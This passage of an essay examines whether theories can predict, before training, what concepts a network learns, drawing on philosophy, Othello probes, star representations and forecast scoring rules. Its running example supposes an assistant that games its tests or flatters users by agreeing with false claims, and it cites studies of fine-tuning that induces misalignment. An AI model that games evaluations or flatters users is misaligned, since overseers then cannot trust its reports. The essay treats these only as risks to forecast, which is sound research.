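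Forecasts of rare and serious harms also need to be much more accurate. Suppose the company has ruled out a flatterer, so the assistant will be either honest or a test-gamer. Releasing it as planned is better than changing the data only if the chance of a test-gamer is below about 4.8%. If the harm from releasing a test-gamer were 10,000 instead of 100, the chance would have to be below 0.04%. No forecaster of AI behaviour has shown close to that reliability. A rough forecast can therefore give the company a good reason to stop or to change its data, but it can't by itself justify a release when the possible harm is this large.

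### Decisions that need finer predictions

"Resistant" or "not resistant" is too coarse a prediction for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think obtaining good training text may be the greater obstacle, since the test questions and documents they used, together with similar material on other dangers, reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. The developer therefore needs to predict how much text would restore the dangerous knowledge and compare that with how much an attacker could collect.

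Developers also need finer predictions when the ability they want to remove is close to one they want to keep. For example, they can filter training data crudely if they only want a model to be bad at medicine, but if they also want it to be good at biology, they have to predict how each extra deletion will affect both subjects.

The finest predictions would be about which parts of a network will hold a piece of knowledge. A developer who plans to edit or monitor those parts can usually look for them after training instead. The developer can also avoid the need for a prediction by choosing where the knowledge goes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small, chosen set of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public model and keep them in a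 version for trusted users.

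## Could a theory predict concepts that people have no words for?

Most forecasts that could guide a developer's decision use ordinary words, such as "flatterer" or "ignorant of biological weapons". But a network learns whatever distinctions reduce its loss, and the learning rule doesn't ensure that people have words for them. A forecaster who works through a list of named concepts will miss the distinction that matters most in the assistant if it has no name.

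Some concepts have no word but are easy to describe in a phrase, and others can be stated only in mathematics. There might also be concepts that no person could grasp. Each kind poses a different difficulty for a theory of training. Three philosophers worked on closely related problems long before anyone trained a large network.

### Grue, rabbits and untranslatable schemes

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examined it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined from 2030 on. Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Yet people who had grown up with "grue" and its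 opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Goodman thought we prefer "green" because we have long used it in predictions that came true.

For the same reason, training data always fit more than one way of grouping new inputs. A forecaster also has to know which groupings training tends to produce, and can't assume that a grouping that is simple to describe in English is simple for the network.

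W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Quine argued that each reading can fit everything the speaker would ever say if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation to match. Räz applies this argument to networks that classify images, but deciding whether a network has learned "aeroplane" or "shiny tube" is easier than Quine's problem, because a researcher can show the network a shiny tube that isn't an aeroplane. A forecast in English therefore needs a list of tests that would distinguish its wording from the likely alternatives.

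Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that we can recognise something as a language only by beginning to interpret it, which means finding much in it that we agree with. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to call it a language. Similarly, evidence that a network has a concept usually consists of facts about what activates the concept and what effects it has, and those facts are the start of a translation.

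Davidson's argument is weaker if "concept" loosely means any distinction that a network has learned to draw and use. Researchers can show that a network sorts its inputs into two groups, and that this sorting affects its output, without being able to say what the members of each group have in common. The argument gives us a reason not to call such sorting a thought, but it doesn't show that the sorting can't exist.

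### Concepts that need a phrase

A forecaster can describe a concept that merely lacks a word of its own. The hard part is thinking of the right description, as research on the board game Othello shows. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

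In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello. Its input was only the names of squares, without the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then tried to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" or "empty" did badly, so the researchers concluded that any representation of the board had no simple linear form. A more flexible probe, which was a small neural network, worked well.

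A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked the same network a slightly different question. They trained linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These were the best results at any layer:

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
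| Flexible | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The first score is about what a probe would get if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc. Slightly under half of the squares are empty on average, so that strategy would score about 74%. The linear probe failed because converting one vocabulary into the other requires multiplication. If black is +1 and white is −1, and the player about to move is labelled in the same way, then

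ownership = colour of the disc × colour of the player to move

which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A linear probe can only add weighted activations, so it can't undo this product. Over a whole game, a black disc is "mine" about half the time and "theirs" the other half, and the two cancel.

"Mine" is a real example of a concept like grue. Defined in terms of black and white, it means "black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones". But if "mine" and "theirs" are the basic terms, then the definition of "black" has to mention the move number.

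The new description also gave Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg a simple way to control the network. They could make it treat a disc as if it had changed sides by adding the probe's directions to the activations. Measured against the altered board, the network's predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

A forecaster might have predicted this vocabulary from the rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that to decide whether a move is legal, a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. The two vocabularies carry the same information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. A forecaster who asked only what a good predictor must remember therefore could not have chosen between them. The forecaster would also have had to consider how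 the network would use the information, because with "mine" and "theirs" the same rule for legal moves works for both players.

The same mistake could easily happen with the assistant. It might track whether the user is likely to reject the next answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the user is displeased. A linear probe for displeasure could then score poorly, and the company might wrongly conclude that the assistant doesn't respond to users' reactions at all.

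### Making up the missing words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that we should add words to the language as we need them. They think familiar labels encourage us to see human concepts in a machine. If researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", they may forget that what it represents probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that longer descriptions using existing words might be enough, but think relying on them would be unworkable, like having to define "house" every time we mention one. They also point out that short words combine easily, as in "houseboat".

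Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put this into practice with Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word, so that a request using the word would produce answers like those in a set of examples. They did this for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples.

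They then asked the model what each new word meant and tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words. One of the words made the model say "like" very often. That word closed the whole gap, but the model's description of it closed only 32%.

More strangely, when asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, the model included "lack" among them. When the researchers requested "a lack answer", the model's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. An English word can therefore have a similar effect on two models, even though no English speaker would expect that effect. So even if a finished model uses a forecaster's word for a predicted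 concept, the model and the forecaster may not mean the same thing by it.

These experiments show that people can attach new words to concepts in a trained model, but the researchers had chosen most of those concepts themselves. Before training, a forecaster could do something similar by giving examples instead of a name: "the network will separate these 200 conversations from those 200". Goodman's problem then applies again, because the examples don't determine how the network will sort the next conversation.

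### Concepts that need an equation

Someone who predicts concepts from equations doesn't have to start with a list of words. The fractal of beliefs in the Mess3 experiments has no everyday name, but anyone with the right tables can draw it before training. The stars are an example from real language models.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models 25 unfinished sentences, such as "stargazers spot X right beside", replacing X with the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear map from the eight strongest components of the activations to positions on the celestial sphere, the imaginary globe on which we see the stars. To test the map, they left out one object at a time and predicted its position from the others. This worked fairly well in six of the seven models, with a median error between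 12° and 21° at the best layers, compared with 90° for random guessing. They reported that the models represent the night sky as a sphere, and asked how well the statistics of text could explain it.

In October, Storan and colleagues answered with their theory of symmetry. Suppose that, as with the months, how often two stars appear together depends only on the angle between them. The theory then predicts that a network's representations of the stars will consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a circle.

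A spherical harmonic gives every point on a sphere a number, and its degree says roughly how quickly the numbers vary from place to place. Let x, y and z be a point's coordinates on a globe of radius 1, with z measured towards the north pole. There are three harmonics of degree 1, and up to a constant they are simply x, y and z. There are five of degree 2, including xy and 3z² − 1, and in general there are 2ℓ + 1 of degree ℓ. Three objects show the difference:

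| Object | Where it is | z (degree 1) | 3z² − 1 (degree 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Near the north celestial pole | about 1 | about 2 |
| Orion | Across the celestial equator | about 0 | about −1 |
| Octans | Around the south celestial pole | about −1 | about 2 |

The degree-1 pattern separates north from south. The degree-2 pattern groups Polaris with Octans, at the opposite end of the sky, and separates both from Orion.

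The size of each pattern depends on the text. If C(t) is the normalised co-occurrence of two objects whose angle has cosine t, every harmonic of degree ℓ appears with amplitude √c_ℓ, where

c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, with t from −1 to 1

Here P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. Suppose C(t) is eᵗ, an invented function that falls smoothly as the angle grows. Then c₁ is about 0.37 and c₂ about 0.07, so the degree-1 patterns are about 2.3 times as large as the degree-2 ones. The three strongest components give x, y and z, so a plot of them looks like a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found part of the actual structure, but the theory predicted more of it in the weaker components.

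Storan and colleagues looked for the rest in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. In Mistral Large 2, they found mostly degree-1 patterns first, then degree 2, then degree 3. The average cosine similarity with the true sky was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the objects. Five of the seven models showed the predicted order clearly. Mixtral 8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b showed little of the structure by any measure.

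This is the best example so far of a theory identifying a structure that nobody had looked for and describing it in terms that few people use. Some of the patterns can be put into words, such as "near either pole rather than the equator", but the wording is partly arbitrary because any rotated mixture of the five degree-2 patterns would do just as well. The theory therefore predicts the five patterns as a set, not as five separate concepts.

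However, the prediction came after the models had been trained, and Storan and colleagues knew about the sphere. Their proofs cover only word embeddings, not activations like these. If the similarity between two objects depends only on the angle between them, harmonics follow mathematically, so the test mainly shows how far that condition holds. In Mistral Large 2, the angle accounted for 49% of the variation in similarity.

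The link to text is even weaker. Storan and colleagues found harmonics in the word counts of four old stargazing guides, but they had chosen those guides from 24 astronomy books because the word counts already followed positions in the sky. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such relation. A forecaster with only general text would have had no reason to predict a sphere. To predict one, the forecaster would have needed to know which kind of writing a model learns about the sky from.

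### Concepts that nobody could grasp

A theory could, in one sense, predict a concept that no person will ever understand, because a pattern that makes no sense to people is no harder to calculate from data than one that does. The theory of word embeddings, for example, produces patterns across 25,000 words, and a computer can compare each one with a trained network whether or not anyone can see what it means.

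Networks that classify images may have concepts that people have no words for. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered many photographs in this way. A network might classify an altered picture as a cat, for example, even though it still looked like a dog to people. They labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. The invisible patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features, must therefore carry real information about what is in a photograph.

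Räz mentions that such patterns may be useful or mere artefacts, and allows that people may be unable to understand some of what a network represents. Räz doesn't count what people can't understand as a concept, a position close to Davidson's. Whether these patterns are called concepts matters less to a forecaster than their effect, since a network that relies on patterns people can't see will make mistakes that no person would expect.

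It is easy, though, to conclude too soon that people can't grasp something. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. Then they searched for a direction v in activation space that satisfied

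v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺ is the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Among the directions that passed, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these fitted human games just as well as AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

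Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

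In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice a queen several moves later. Every step uses ideas that chess players know, but the combination surprised them. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to label without oversimplifying. Their best description of another concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

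The study was small and had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general. It is still decent evidence that experts can learn a concept from examples when nobody can define it. Schut and colleagues went further than the evidence in their 2023 preprint when they described AlphaZero's knowledge as ultimately not beyond human grasp. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so we can't tell from their results whether people could learn the 97.6% that failed it. Many of those may have been useless or too specific to one position, but some may have been too hard.

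### Must a network that generalises be understandable?

Optimists would say that people can understand everything important that a network learns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that people can understand the algorithms with which neural networks generalise. The argument for it is that a network can do well on new data only by exploiting regularities. Regularities can be captured in shorter descriptions, and good explanations are short descriptions too. So a network that generalises must contain some structure for people to find, although one that has merely memorised its examples may have no such explanation.

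Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture that their field needs, but that need isn't a reason to think it true. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Goodman's puzzle adds to this problem, because the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. Converting "mine" into "black" takes only one extra fact, which player is to move. But a rule built from thousands of a network's own distinctions might be short in the network's terms and too long to follow in ours. The non-robust features are also a problem for the optimistic view, since they generalise to new photographs although nobody can see them.

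Future networks may be harder to understand than present ones. Language models have become much better at producing text that people find sensible, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that improvement narrows the gap between human and machine concepts only while machines are approaching human ability. Once machines surpass it, they argue, machines will do things that we, by definition, don't yet know how to do. The chess study suggests that people can learn at least some of the concepts such machines use, but it relied on world champions and a game with clear right answers.

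### From a pattern to a decision

A developer can't work out what to do about an unnamed pattern just by predicting it correctly. For example, nobody knows what language models use their sphere of stars for. The models can give the positions of stars far more precisely than the sphere represents them. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for coordinates, even gpt-oss-120b, the model with the weakest sphere, could place more than 70% of the objects to within 1°. A correct prediction of every harmonic would not have shown how accurately any of the models could locate a star.

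Suppose a forecaster analyses the conversations that the assistant's users have rated and calculates that training will strengthen a certain pattern, an eigenvector with thousands of entries and no obvious meaning. The company could still read the conversations in which the pattern is strongest, or check whether the answers users approved of in them were often false. If they were, the company could remove those ratings without naming the pattern.

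But this works only for conversations that the company already has. Before the company can decide whether to let the assistant answer questions about drug overdoses, somebody must predict when the pattern will be active in such conversations and how it will change the answer.

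## How to score a prediction made before training

A company that acts on such a forecast has the best reason to trust the forecaster if their earlier forecasts were right where a sensible person without the theory would have been wrong. To check this fairly, someone has to decide before training what the forecaster may look at, what to measure, and how to score the result.

### What the forecaster may look at

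Under the strictest rule, someone forecasting that the assistant will agree with more than 15% of users' false claims sees only the architecture, the data, the objective and the settings of the run. Calculating word vectors from word counts nearly meets this rule. A looser rule also allows constants fitted to earlier runs, such as the 57 that Brown and Young used for their maze agents. A correct forecast under the looser rule shows that the new run resembled the earlier ones in the way the method assumes, which may not help much with a new design.

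A forecaster who can train smaller pilot versions of the assistant can measure their behaviour and extrapolate, so some of the credit for an accurate prediction belongs to the pilots. Early checkpoints, copies of the network saved partway through the run itself, provide even more information. They may already contain the concept, in which case the forecaster is partly reporting an observation. They also show the effects of the run's random seed, and they become available only after the company has spent part of its budget.

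All four kinds of forecast can be useful, but a theory should get credit only for improving on a simple method that uses the same information. If pilot models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters agreed with 6%, 8% and 10% of false claims, anyone could guess 12% for a model with 8 billion by extending the pattern, so a theory that also predicts 12% should get no credit for it.

When the forecaster is a language model, it may have already read the answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) therefore tested its forecaster on 1,585 pairs of research ideas published after the underlying model's cut-off date. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids its forecaster to search the web, or to infer anything from the order of the items or from the possibility that the experiment has already taken place.

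### What would count as success

The same prompt requires the forecaster's median estimate of the improvement in one specified run and rules out an average over seeds. That average can be far from the result of any one run when some runs succeed and others fail, as happened with some networks that learned to add.

The forecaster also needs a threshold that ordinary noise won't cross. Chen and colleagues, who forecast misalignment from training data, asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after fine-tuning. They counted a failure only if the increase in bad answers was fairly consistent across the questions, according to a standard significance test, and the average increase exceeded a limit. They set this limit using harmless training runs, so that at most 5% of other harmless runs would exceed it. They also randomised the letter of the bad option, because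 a model that had merely come to prefer "B" might otherwise have looked misaligned.

The choice of questions can matter more than the threshold. For models trained on insecure code, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) contrasts a misalignment rate of 20% on selected questions with 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Someone who chose between these sets afterwards could score a forecast of "about 20%" as either right or badly wrong.

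Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the assistant's true rate of agreeing with false claims is 15.5%, a test of 1,000 conversations will give a rate below 15% about a third of the time. A forecaster should avoid a threshold close to the expected result, or ask for a test with more conversations.

### What to compare it with

Different baselines rule out different simple explanations of a success. Comparing a forecast with the base rate shows whether the forecaster did better than someone who always gives the most common answer. The human experts who judged Ye and colleagues' datasets did no better than that. Fitting a flexible method to shuffled labels shows how good a fit it can find when there is no real pattern. Testing a probe on an untrained network shows how much it can read before the network has learned anything.

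A base rate depends on which earlier cases count as similar. In a made-up example, 20% of all fine-tuning runs make a model more sycophantic, but 60% of runs on users' ratings do. A forecast of 70% is far above the first base rate but close to the second. The organiser should choose the base rate before the run, preferring the one that is hardest to beat.

A weak baseline can make progress look much larger than it is. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model to pick the better of two research ideas, which raised its accuracy from 20.13% to 77.1%. That is a gain of about 57 percentage points, but the trained model beat random guessing, which would get about 50%, by only about 27 points.

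The most demanding comparison is with experts who don't use the theory, a group that now includes language models. In the 2025 test on pairs of ideas, a system built on GPT-4.1 chose correctly 64.4% of the time in language-processing research, well ahead of the human experts. *TasteVal* (2026) measured the related skill of choosing which experiments to run, and scored the best model at 2.30 times the level of its human experts. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly certain that the model was ahead, but unclear by how much.

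Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict scores instead of making choices. Three language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Half the requests were for changes that would improve the score and half for changes that would worsen it, so a forecaster could not do well by simply predicting improvement. Five models then saw the existing program, its score and the exact change to the code, and predicted the new score. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the changes and reached an R² of 0.49. Its R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

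These experiments were about competition scores, not concepts, but they suggest that anyone with a theory of what networks learn should first ask a leading model the same question and see whether the theory predicts the answer better.

The R² that Bansal and colleagues used measures how closely the predictions follow a straight line, whatever its slope. A forecaster who always predicted exactly half the true change would therefore get a perfect R². All five models underestimated large changes, and this R² doesn't penalize that consistently. When the score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. The measure works for ranking ideas, but a company that wants to know whether a dangerous tendency will exceed a limit needs a stricter rule that also penalizes predictions of the wrong size.

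### Scoring a probability

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Subtracting the baseline's score gives the forecaster's gain:

gain = log₂(p / b)

The gain over the baseline is log₂(p/b), where p is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and b is the baseline's. Suppose a theory assigns a probability of 0.7 to an outcome whose base rate is 0.2. If the outcome happens, the gain is log₂(0.7/0.2), or about 1.8 bits. If it doesn't, p is 0.3 and b is 0.8, so the theory loses about 1.4 bits.

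If 0.7 is the true probability, the theory will gain an average of 0.84 bits per forecast. If the base rate is the true probability, the theory will lose an average of 0.77 bits. The gains from separate forecasts add up, and a total of 10 bits means the results were about 1,000 times as probable under the theory as under the base rate. A correct theory would need about a dozen forecasts like this one to reach 10 bits. The forecasts should cover separate training runs, since twelve questions about one run may all depend on the same accident.

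The Brier score is the squared error of the probability:

Brier score = (p − o)²

In this formula, p is the probability of the event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, the theory scores 0.09 and the baseline 0.64 if the event happens. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.04.

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

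q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score is also best at p = q. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% probability that the assistant will game its tests, another gives 0.01%, and it does game them. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are −6.6 and −13.3 bits, a difference that matters if the company was deciding whether it could accept the risk. But if an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 0, their total logarithmic score becomes minus infinity,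 so an organiser may want to forbid probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

Some forecasts are about a whole pattern of behaviour rather than one event. Suppose the finished assistant agrees with 15% of false claims, corrects 75% and dodges the other 10%, and the forecast was 20%, 70% and 10%. Researchers can sample thousands of answers from the same network, so they can compare the two distributions directly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

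D = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x) / Q(x)]

P is the observed distribution and Q the predicted one. The divergence here is 0.012 bits, about 98% lower than the 0.53 bits for a forecast of equal chances. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used this measure for its agents' choices. Divergence is unsuitable when the uncertainty is about which kind of assistant training will produce. The company will see only one result, so it should use the logarithmic or the Brier score.

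### Credit for taking a risk

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought his colleagues gave theories too much credit for easy predictions. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he writes that nobody is impressed when a theory of weather correctly predicts rain sometime next April. It is more interesting if the theory names the five days it will rain, and very interesting if it also gives the amount for each day. In a companion paper, *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he defines the risk of a prediction by how improbable the result would be without the theory.

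Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster can gain at most log₂(1/b) bits, where b is the outcome's baseline probability. This maximum is 1 bit for an outcome with even odds and about 10 bits for one with a chance of one in a thousand.

Meehl's complaint applies to many forecasts about features. On a personality test of 550 items, men and women differed significantly on all but 43, because in psychology almost everything correlates with almost everything else. Meehl (1967) had already concluded that better measurement makes a theory harder to confirm if it predicts a number, but easier to confirm if it predicts only a direction. Large networks are probably similar. With enough labelled conversations, a probe could find some trace of displeasure in almost any large network, so the prediction "the network will encode displeasure better than chance" is very unlikely to be wrong.

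Meehl also proposed an index for comparing broad and narrow predictions, which Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains:

C = (1 − miss / range) · (1 − width / range)

The range covers the values that seemed plausible beforehand, the width is how much of that range the prediction allows, and the miss is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the prediction. Suppose rates of agreement from 0% to 50% seemed plausible, and the assistant's rate is 20%. "Below 25%" is correct and scores 0.50. "Between 14% and 16%" misses by 4 percentage points but scores 0.88, which is 0.92 for closeness times 0.96 for narrowness. Meehl intended this, because a risky prediction that narrowly misses can tell us more than a safe one that is correct.

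However, the index is easy to exploit when used alone. Someone with no theory could always predict the middle of the range, "between 24% and 26%". If every rate from 0% to 50% were equally likely, this prediction would score 0.74 on average, well above the 0.50 for a correct prediction of "below 25%". The index therefore needs a baseline as much as any other score does.

The logarithmic score avoids this problem. Suppose the baseline again treats every rate from 0% to 50% as equally likely. A forecaster who gives "below 25%" a probability of 0.9 gains 0.85 bits if the rate falls there. A forecaster who gives "between 12.5% and 17.5%" a probability of 0.5 gains 2.3 bits if the rate falls there, despite being less confident. But if the rate is 20%, the narrow forecast loses 0.85 bits, the same as for any other miss. A forecaster who wants credit for near misses should state a probability for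 every part of the range.

### Predicting and fitting

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for fitting one that was already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that the timing itself adds nothing. In his view, people who state a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the hypothesis more credible.

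Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue for the value of prediction. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, recites them and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both predict heads for the hundredth toss, but we would trust only the second person, who evidently has some method that works.

Fitting known data can still provide good evidence. In Colin Howson's example, an urn holds an unknown proportion of black tickets. If 30% of a large number of draws are black, we have good reason to believe that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, although we chose that number to fit the draws. We can infer this because we already know how the draws work and have only one number to estimate. A theory fitted to known results should worry us more the more freely it could have been adjusted.

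This suggests asking whether anyone used a result to build the theory, which is a more useful test than the result's date. Astronomers knew about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, but Einstein had not used it to build the theory. The table sorts some successes from earlier sections by this test. "Foretold" means that the result followed from a theory that nobody had fitted to it.

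| Subject | Explained afterwards | Foretold |
|---|---|---|
| Words for times | Months lie on a circle | Years trace Lissajous curves, and a probe's error in reading them falls at a calculated rate |
| Stars | Language models represent the sky roughly as a sphere | Weaker components follow finer patterns on the sphere |
| Beliefs about hidden states | The probe's error turned upwards in a very long run | The beliefs form a fractal, and the rising error later levels off |
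| Modular addition | Networks add angles on circles | A network learns waves of unequal strength from strongest to weakest |
| Maze agents | Old goals keep some value after new training | The choices of agents with two training stages follow from constants fitted to agents with one |

Plotting one wave against another traces a Lissajous curve. For example, plotting cos 2t against sin t gives the parabola y = 1 − 2x². Karkada and colleagues derived such curves for historical years, with only one adjustable number, and found them in word embeddings. They call the curves and the falling probe error novel predictions.

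Some of the other entries are weaker. The language models that represent the stars already existed when the theory appeared. Brown and Young had already studied agents with two training stages when they designed their method, so those agents may have influenced the method's form, though they didn't supply its constants. Without a dated public record, readers of a paper usually can't tell whether its authors derived a curve before or after plotting the data.

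### Two predictions that failed

In May 2026 one researcher tested a simple theory of features by putting predictions for two small networks in a public repository before training the networks. The theory was that a transformer encodes a feature in its activations if and only if it needs that feature to predict the next token.

One network learned to write out routes through mazes. The next step depends on the current square and the goal, not on the starting square, so the starting square should have been missing from the activations late in a route. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting square would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.15, so the prediction was wrong.

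The researcher then weakened the theory by adding that attention copies early inputs forward whether or not they are useful. He or she tested the new version on a network trained on 1995 records of requests to NASA's web servers. According to this version, the size of the first request in a session should be readable, and it was, with a gap of 0.17. A running count of large responses should not be readable, because the network would have to calculate it. But the count was readable too, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after correcting for the position in the session.

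After this, the researcher gave up the general theory and kept only the claim about copying, giving it about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test. The researcher credits that claim with two successes, but the maze result had inspired it, so only the other success, the size of the first request, was a real prediction. The failures don't refute the theory of belief states, which allows a network to keep information it doesn't need.

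A defender of the original theory could still blame the failed prediction on something else. As Meehl points out, a prediction follows from a theory together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, and a failure doesn't show which of them was false. Perhaps the maze network had not properly learned its task, which the researcher had checked only through its average prediction error. Meehl thought such a defence reasonable for a theory with a record of successful risky predictions, but this theory had very few. Meehl would also judge a repair by whether it leads to new predictions that come true, and by that standard the first repair partly succeeded.

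The researcher had registered thresholds but no probabilities. We therefore know that the predictions failed, but can't calculate how many bits to subtract from the theory's score for them.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Scoring is further advanced in data attribution, where researchers predict how a network would have turned out with different training examples. *Datamodels* (2022) did this for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each test picture, it used training runs on subsets of the data to assign a number to every training picture. It then predicted the output of a network trained on a new subset by adding up the numbers for the pictures in that subset. These sums almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 networks trained on the same subset.

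Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, needed only one completed run. They gave every training example a weight w, equal to 1 if the example is included and 0 if it isn't, and calculated how a slight change in each weight would have changed the final network's output f. The prediction for any other set of weights is

predicted f = f(all examples) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ − 1)

If the derivative for one thumbs-up rating is 0.002, removing that rating should lower the output by 0.002. A computer gets the derivatives by working backwards through every step of training.

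The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the network many times, each time leaving out a different random set of examples, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. With 1% of the data removed, the MAGIC method scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where existing methods reached 0.25. It scored 0.97 on the language model Gemma 2B, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

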